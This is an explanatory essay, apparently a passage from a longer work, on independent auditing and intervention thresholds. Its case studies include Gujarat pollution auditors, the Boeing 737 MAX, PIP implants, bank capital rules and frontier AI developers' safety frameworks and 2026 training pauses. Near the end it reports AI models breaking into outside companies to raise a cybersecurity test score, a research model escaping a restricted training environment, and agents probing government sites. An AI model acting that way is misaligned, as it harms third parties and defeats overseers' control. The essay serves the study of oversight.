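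*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts. For an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon, they could be:

- **Objective:** the model must not make it significantly easier for a novice to produce a dangerous pathogen.
- **Argument:** the model knows some of the necessary facts, but its filters block the dangerous answers.
- **Evidence:** experts graded the model's answers with the filters off, and skilled testers spent several weeks attacking the filters.
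- **Scope:** the argument covers this version of the model, running on the developer's own servers with the filters on.

Setting out the reasoning this way makes it easier to challenge. A reader might object that several weeks is too short, or that someone who stole the model could remove the filters. A list of test scores would not reveal these assumptions. The developer can also combine several kinds of evidence, none of which would be enough alone.

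But a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, but an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the document was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years.

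In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They describe a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That context is hard to define for a general-purpose model.

OpenAI adopted safety cases as a goal in September 2026. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. This moves the check earlier than release, which makes sense if a model can do harm during training. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

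OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. OpenAI also writes the documentation itself, and no regulator has to accept it before training continues, so the arrangement lacks the outside decision that Cullen wanted for oil platforms.

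## Whether outside examiners stay independent

An outside examiner can challenge a company's own account of its safety, but the company often chooses the examiner and pays the fee. An examiner who finds too many faults may lose the work to a more lenient rival. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

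### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could not examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that typically cost about $800 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors and plant staff told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200.

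The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, which ran for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
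- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter received $700.

Near the end, the engineers also re-checked some plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect a re-check. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings just below the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it).

| System | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
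|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the re-checks found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

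About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at the reformed plants than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the few most extreme readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limits. It rarely punished small violations severely, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it usually threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off.

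The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at the reformed plants when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. But pay alone probably does not explain the result. By the paper's estimates, taking the measurements added about $520 to the cost of an audit. In the second year, an auditor who invented the figures would still have received at least $700, more than the roughly $530 an accurate auditor would have had left from the $1,050 after taking the measurements. Because of the re-checks, auditors probably also feared losing future work or their licence.

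The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The examiners on the Boeing 737 MAX were less independent than Gujarat's auditors, who worked for separate firms. The people acting for the FAA were Boeing employees, and they did not pass on several important warnings.

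The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

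Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, in normal flight as a "major" failure, two classes below catastrophic. The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond correctly. If Boeing had rated it as catastrophic, the software could not have relied on one sensor, because the FAA does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic.

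Boeing had evidence that pilots could take longer to respond to an unwanted activation than the four seconds federal guidelines assume. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The rules did not require Boeing to disclose the test.

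In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because they feared that calling it a new function would lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan.

Other employees in the same role raised relevant concerns. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one questioned how pilots would cope with repeated activations. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the committee found that the 2016 warning never reached the FAA. The case supports one argument for delegation, that a manufacturer's engineers know its designs best, but their knowledge stayed inside the company and did not protect anyone.

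In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail much further at low speed. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

The FAA first kept the right to review MCAS but delegated final approval to Boeing late in the process, according to an inspector general's report covered by Insurance Journal (2020). By 2016 the agency had delegated 87 percent of the certification work, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. It certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing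 all 189 people on board. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These results are worrying, but they do not show that pressure caused the MCAS decisions. The inspector general also found evidence of undue pressure at Boeing during those years, but none of the cases he identified directly concerned the MAX. Democratic staff members wrote the House report after both crashes, when it was much easier to see which warnings had mattered.

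In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The inspector general also found that the process did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The failure was therefore partly in the rules, which allowed the FAA to approve a system it did not fully understand.

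Using only government employees would not have removed the pressure on examiners. FAA managers overruled their own specialists about lightning protection on the Boeing 787. Even after the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, according to Senate Commerce Committee staff.

### Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks

Newer evidence is more favourable to delegation. Starting in September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported that, over eight months, its findings on production quality had been comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. It returned the whole task to Boeing on July 20.

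Alternating weeks allows a good comparison because a new supplier or a faster production line would affect both sets of aircraft about equally. But the FAA gave no figures in its announcement. Quality may also have been unusually good in both sets of weeks, because Boeing's staff knew that the agency was watching. When the FAA (2025) announced the arrangement, it said that more of its inspectors would observe critical stages of assembly.

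Eight months is also too short to reveal differences in rare faults. Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft and none later proved to have a serious fault. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as 1.5 percent for either side.

The comparison is even weaker evidence about design approval. Inspectors issuing an airworthiness certificate mostly check that an aircraft matches its approved design, which leaves little room for judgement. Engineers approving the design itself must judge matters such as how quickly a frightened crew will recognise a fault. MCAS and its single sensor were part of the MAX's approved design, so even a perfect inspection at the end of production would have passed them.

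The FAA could have its engineers repeat a random sample of the design findings it delegates to Boeing, without telling Boeing which ones, as college engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. There are too few new designs for Boeing and the FAA to approve them in alternate weeks.

### The PIP breast implants

TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body separate from the manufacturer, certified the breast implants of the French company PIP from 1997. From about 2001, PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants, and the case led the EU to tighten its rules on medical devices.

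TÜV Rheinland examined the implant's design documents and PIP's procedures for controlling production. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The auditors did not test the finished implants or inspect the company's business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

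In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but did require them to act on evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, but that may not be why the audits failed. If a government had assigned the auditors at random and they had followed the same routine, PIP could have deceived them too. An examiner needs the power to look for hidden evidence as well as independence from the company.

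### When governments do the work themselves

In the nine auditing regimes that Stein and colleagues compared, public bodies did more of the auditing where the danger to third parties was greater, and also where a few companies dominated the market. Where the danger was lower, efficiency mattered more, and the auditing could go to whoever already had the staff, expertise and access.

The study counts aviation among the industries where officials are heavily involved, but Boeing's employees did most of the certification work on the MAX. An agency can have authority over every step and still examine little of the evidence directly. The study also assumes that an arrangement works well when the auditors' strengths suit the industry, and its nine cases are too few to test this.

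For AI, Stein and colleagues particularly want public bodies to take part in tests that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could audit a developer's management and security, and test models from the outside, under public supervision. Governments could also appoint private specialists to get outside expertise without letting the developer choose its examiners. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for this work.

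### Evaluators who depend on AI developers

Frontier AI developers usually choose their own outside evaluators and often pay them. An evaluator that criticises a developer too sharply may not get another invitation. METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It still needs a developer's permission to examine a model before release.

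The developer also decides how much the evaluator can see. With "black-box" access, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers, as a customer would. If the model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, they may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. With "white-box" access, they can study the model's internal activity, and might find signs that it detects that it is being tested. "Grey-box" access lies between the two.

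Evaluators often have little time as well. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. Evaluators in a hurry can easily miss a rare but dangerous behaviour. A developer can therefore get a favourable report from honest evaluators by giving them too little time or access. TÜV Rheinland's auditors also saw too little at PIP, although they could have asked to see more.

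### The US government's testing centre

A public testing centre does not need an AI company's fees, but it may depend on politicians instead. The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October 2026 the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

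In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closely with the president could bring it more influence and money.

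There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But outsiders would struggle to tell, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre has also had no permanent leader for months. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned a few months later.

The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee cost $250,000, that would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. A centre this small must rely heavily on what developers choose to show it, even if no politician interferes.

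The National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its findings even when they embarrass the FAA, is a better model of public independence. Congress could protect the testing centre in a similar way by giving its director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish its results, except details that would help an attacker.

### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy addresses a different way in which an examination can fail.

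| Remedy | What it guards against | Evidence | Difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign examiners and pay them from a common fund | Companies choosing a lenient examiner | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package | Few evaluators are qualified, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems |
| Have a second examiner repeat a random sample | False or careless reports | Part of the same package | Two honest evaluators may get different results |
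| Give examiners wide access and make unannounced visits | Hidden evidence | PIP deceived auditors who announced their visits | Visitors could leak a model's weights or trade secrets |
| Require delegated staff to report concerns to the regulator | Warnings that stay inside the company | Boeing's staff raised concerns about MCAS that did not reach the FAA | The regulator needs experts who can understand the warnings |
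| Use government examiners | Dependence on the company's money | Common where third parties face serious harm, but nobody has measured how well it works | Political pressure and small budgets |

The strongest evidence is for assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, combined with re-checking their work. Proposals for a common fund to pay AI evaluators would copy only part of this. In Gujarat, without re-checks, a randomly assigned auditor could still have invented figures or taken a bribe. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of AI companies.

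Re-checks worked in Gujarat partly because two engineers could measure the same chemical at the same chimney. Some AI tests can be repeated in a similar way. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts, two evaluators who each run 1,000 attempts under the same conditions will usually each count between 11 and 29 successes, so a report of none would be suspicious. But repeating a measurement can't settle a disagreement between evaluators about whether a developer could lose control of its model.

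More honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was already willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants at least once. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, do not let officials withdraw an AI model, however bad an evaluator's report is.

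## Whether agreed intervention thresholds are acted on

An intervention threshold is meant to ensure in advance that those in charge will be willing to act, as Gujarat's regulator already was. For example, researchers might decide beforehand which result will lead them to stop a trial, or legislators might set the reading at which a bank must be closed. People disagree about how much discretion the person in charge should have once the threshold is reached.

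Supporters of fixed thresholds think people decide better before they are under pressure. In an invented example, a warning sign at a chemical plant means a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm. Ignoring the sign costs society $100 million on average, so a shutdown costing $40 million is worthwhile. But the $40 million is certain and immediate, and a manager who keeps the plant running will avoid an accident 999 times out of 1,000 and seem to have been right. A rule agreed beforehand takes the choice away from that manager and saves the time people would otherwise spend arguing.

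Supporters of discretion reply that a threshold covers only what somebody thought to measure, so it may miss a serious danger or be crossed because of something harmless. People can also manipulate the measurement without reducing the danger, as Gujarat's auditors did when they reported many results just below the legal limit.

### Clinical trials

Some of the strictest thresholds apply to the first human trials of cancer drugs. These drugs are often too toxic for healthy volunteers, so researchers give them to patients and raise the dose in steps. Under the traditional "3+3" rule:

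1. Three patients take the lowest dose, and doctors watch for a few weeks for side effects that the trial plan defines as unacceptable.
2. If none of the three has such an effect, the next three patients take a higher dose.
3. If one does, three more patients take the same dose. The trial moves to a higher dose only if none of the new patients is affected.
4. If two or more patients at one dose are affected, the increases stop. Researchers then usually recommend the dose below, after checking it on six patients.

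If a dose causes unacceptable effects in a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that the trial moves past it is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³

The first term is the chance that none of three patients is affected, and the second is the chance that exactly one is and none of the next three are. A dose that harms 10 percent of patients passes 91 percent of the time, and one that harms half passes 17 percent of the time. Newer methods use the results from every dose and usually find the right one more often in simulations. But they need a statistician, whereas any doctor can apply the 3+3 rule and nobody can argue about what it requires.

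In larger trials, frequent checking produces false alarms. If researchers test a drug that has no effect five times during a trial, each time with a 5 percent risk of error, they have about a 14 percent chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once. Statisticians therefore require much stronger evidence at early checks. The table gives the limits for five checks under a method that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug had no effect.

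| Share of the planned data | Trial may stop if the p-value is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.0084 |
| 80% | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.041 |

An independent monitoring board usually makes these checks. Its members are doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug, and they see the results while the company and the trial's own doctors do not. The board may recommend continuing after the results cross a limit, for example if it suspects an error in the data, or stopping before the results cross one.

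The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how well an agreed threshold can work. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors commonly gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. In 1987 a US government institute began CAST to test whether the drugs also prevented deaths. The original plan was to test only for a benefit, because hardly anyone expected harm. The monitoring board added a limit for harm before it saw any results.

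In April 1989 the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, crossed that limit, and the institute stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Doctors relying on their own judgement had prescribed these drugs for years without noticing the harm, because a death after a heart attack did not seem unusual.

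The case also partly supports discretion. A third drug, moricizine, had not crossed the limit, so researchers continued to test it. They stopped in 1991, after 17 of 665 patients had died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 on a placebo. A board that had reasoned by analogy with the first two drugs might have protected some of those patients. But the institute had good reason to continue, because doctors were still prescribing moricizine and nobody knew whether it was dangerous.

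CAST was also easier to stop than many dangerous activities. The institute paying for it did not earn money from the drugs, and the people reading the results had nothing to lose by ending it.

### Aircraft in service

When someone finds a fault in an airliner already in use, FAA engineers estimate how many crashes it would cause if nobody corrected it. They multiply the expected number of failures over the fleet's remaining life by the chance that a failure leads to a crash, which often depends on how the pilots respond. They also estimate deaths and the risk to an individual passenger. If the result for the fleet is above 0.02, the FAA must at least issue an airworthiness directive, according to The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state.

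After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have 15.4 more crashes over its life, killing 2,921 people. That is 770 times the guideline. The FAA assumed that five people on the ground would die for every 100 killed on board, so about 140 of the 2,921 would have been third parties.

The FAA completed the estimate on December 3 but did not ground the aircraft until March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes.

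The FAA had done what the threshold required by issuing a directive on November 7 that reminded pilots how to respond if MCAS pushed the nose down, though the directive did not name the software. The FAA later described the December estimate as support for that directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*. Boeing told FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. The weakness was therefore in the threshold itself, which required no stronger action for a result of 15.4 than for a result of 0.03.

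Officials also expected Boeing to correct the software by July 2019, and the risk over a few months looked small. If each of the 4,800 aircraft in the forecast flew for 30 years and the risk were spread evenly, a crash would happen about once in 9,400 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of another crash would be about 2 percent if about 350 aircraft flew for the seven months until July.

That figure depends on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would respond wrongly. If one in ten would, the chance rises to about 20 percent. The evidence for the one-in-100 assumption was poor, and the FAA had apparently never heard about the Boeing test pilot who responded too slowly in a simulator. Two crews were known to have faced the fault in service, on consecutive days in the same Lion Air aircraft, and one of them had crashed. The directive was meant to prepare later crews better, but nobody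 had measured whether it did.

Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he once chose such a number for a different aircraft by asking several FAA pilots. Their answers varied widely, and he settled on 1 in 100. Another reasonable choice could have changed the result greatly.

It is also unclear which FAA leaders knew about the estimate, and the agency refused to say. Its Seattle office reviewed the estimate on December 11, but Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told congressional staff he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the first crash to two senior congressmen as a "one-off".

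Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences to review the method. The panel recommended that the FAA account for uncertainty in its estimates, study how crews actually behave, and have outsiders check important analyses. It found that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method. The FAA would not discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel.

### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, has a more graduated system. Since 2000 it has given each safety problem a colour, based mainly on how much the problem adds to the yearly chance of core damage.

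| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | Usual response to a single problem |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million | The company corrects it, and routine inspections continue |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC inspects the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The NRC carries out a broader inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A large team inspects the plant, and the NRC considers further orders |

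For example, suppose a broken pump raises the chance of core damage by 5 in 100,000 per year while it is broken. If it stays broken for 36 days, about a tenth of a year, the added chance is about 5 in a million and the problem is rated white. The company must accept the inspection, though it can dispute the calculation.

A colour rating does not by itself close a reactor, though, and the NRC had no clear rule for deciding whether to shut down Davis-Besse in Ohio. In August 2001, after engineers found cracked metal tubes in the lids of similar reactors, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it next refuelled the reactor, around the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by December 31, but after negotiations they let it run until February 16, 2002.

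In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of an American football through the steel lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure water.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the delay, and that staff had acted as if they needed absolute proof of danger. In 2004 Congress's auditors found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so its staff had used guidance meant for changes to operating licences. The auditors also found that the staff's risk estimate was too low but still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. No rule required a shutdown above that level, so staff could treat it as one consideration among several.

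All of Davis-Besse's colour ratings were green before the hole was discovered, because the NRC can rate only problems that someone has found. The NRC rated the hole red in 2003 and kept the plant closed until 2004. A threshold would have helped only if it had applied to suspected cracks, and in 2001 the suspicion was strong enough for staff to draft an order.

### Banks

American bank regulators have had less choice about whether to intervene since the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. During the crisis, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover. Some made riskier loans and lost more, and the crisis eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress passed a law that tied specific actions to a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the government's insurance fund do.

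The table gives one of several ratios that regulators check. It compares capital with the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily.

| Category | Capital ratio | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | Nothing further |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and limit its growth |
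| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Regulators must take stronger steps, such as making the bank sell new shares or find a buyer |
| Critically undercapitalised | Owners' tangible equity is 2% or less of total assets | Regulators must generally close or take over the bank within 90 days |

The law lets regulators delay the final step only if they document why another course would be better. Officials must therefore justify waiting, whereas at Davis-Besse the burden fell on those who wanted to act.

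The law seems to have made banks more cautious. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital ratios in response to it without making riskier loans to compensate. Other changes in the 1990s, including a strong economy, make it hard to isolate the law's effect.

It worked less well in the financial crisis that began in 2007. Congress's auditors reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the process because it lacked capital, and then failed, had caused a loss to the insurance fund. Capital signals trouble late because it falls only after a bank admits that its loans have gone bad.

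The same weakness appeared at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The bank had bought long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let it record most of them at their original cost because it intended to hold them until they were repaid. At the end of 2022 its capital ratio was about 16 percent, so regulators classed it as well capitalised. But its unrecorded losses on these bonds were about $15 billion, and its owners' equity was about $16 billion. If it had recorded the losses, its equity, ignoring tax, would have been about half a percent of its $209 billion in assets, far below the 2 percent line.

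On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed to raise money. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and California closed the bank the day after. The bank had gone from the best category to failure without triggering any of the required actions.

Supervisors' judgement did not save the bank either. Federal Reserve supervisors had recorded 31 unresolved problems there, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not acted forcefully enough. They had seen problems that the ratio did not show, but no deadline required them to act.

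### Company thresholds for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers write their own thresholds, usually in terms of what a model can do. The table summarises three of their frameworks.

| Developer | Thresholds | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For example, models that could greatly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, or that could replace the company's researchers | The company publishes its analysis of the risk and describes its safeguards, but does not generally promise to stop |
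| OpenAI | "High" if a model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, "Critical" if it could open new ones | Adequate safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Google | "Critical capability levels", with tests meant to give warning before a model reaches them | A plan to reduce the risk, and a review of the safety case before release |

Results for AI thresholds are harder to interpret than a bank's capital ratio. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if AI progresses at twice its usual rate and automated research is a plausible cause. In the example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), models that normally improve ninefold in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, would have to improve 81-fold in a year. Staff must then judge how fast progress would have been without automated research.

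Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, acknowledging that it had proved difficult to define in practice. Under the July wording, a model would not cross it merely by making progress dramatically faster than it would have been without AI, because other causes could slow progress by as much and leave the overall rate unchanged. A reasonable argument for this wording is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. However, a bank cannot change the 8 percent threshold as it approaches it.

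Company thresholds have led to action. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of outside users was the greater danger. The change may have been sensible, but an outside regulator would have had more reason than Anthropic did to ask for evidence before agreeing to it.

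### Anthropic's February 2026 change

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In the 2024 version, it still promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes more modest plans for itself.

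Anthropic's main reason is competition. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast the field moved, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It also found its earlier lists of required safeguards too rigid for models that nobody had built yet.

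A reader's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates the competition argument with numbers. If AI development has an 80 percent chance of going well when a careful company leads and only 60 percent when any other company does, the careful company makes things worse by stopping alone. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but every company in a race may believe that it is the careful one. The argument also assumes that stopping would not persuade any rival or government to slow down. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the result in its title, since each company may prefer that all of them slow down but still continue because the others might not.

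Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed in two cases. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own precautions are weaker.

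These conditions will rarely be met. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Dario Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will therefore seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead, and it may not learn enough about its competitors' precautions to satisfy the other condition. It added in April that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it would use its own judgement to decide whether to do so.

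Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, criticises this reliance on judgement across the industry. He calls for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down (Fortune, 2026). Such pacing would address Anthropic's concern about competition better than the old pledge did, because a rule that bound every developer would not put the careful ones at a disadvantage. Anthropic says that outside bodies should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

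### The 2026 pauses

AI developers nevertheless paused several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its training.

The next slowdown is the clearest case of a company acting on its own threshold. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some work and slowed the model's development. Like the 1938 drug law, this response treated a lack of evidence as a reason to wait. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it strengthened its safeguards rather than abandoning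 the release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. But on September 20 another research model escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training of its latest models until October 1, the second such pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

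The July and September pauses followed incidents rather than measurements. They show that OpenAI will stop after a visible failure, which is easier than stopping because of a test result when everything seems to be going well.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Anthropic had earlier paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It may extend the training delay if progress by January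 is unsatisfactory.

Anthropic took these costly steps without being legally required to. But it has not published a measurement that led to the delay or one that would end it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met its own standard. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. A third replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim. There is no evidence that the claim is false, but a published threshold would reduce the need to guess.

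Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei expects smaller-scale research, which continues during the delay, to recover some of the lost time. He still calls the delay "very substantial" because six weeks can matter in a contest between companies a few months apart.

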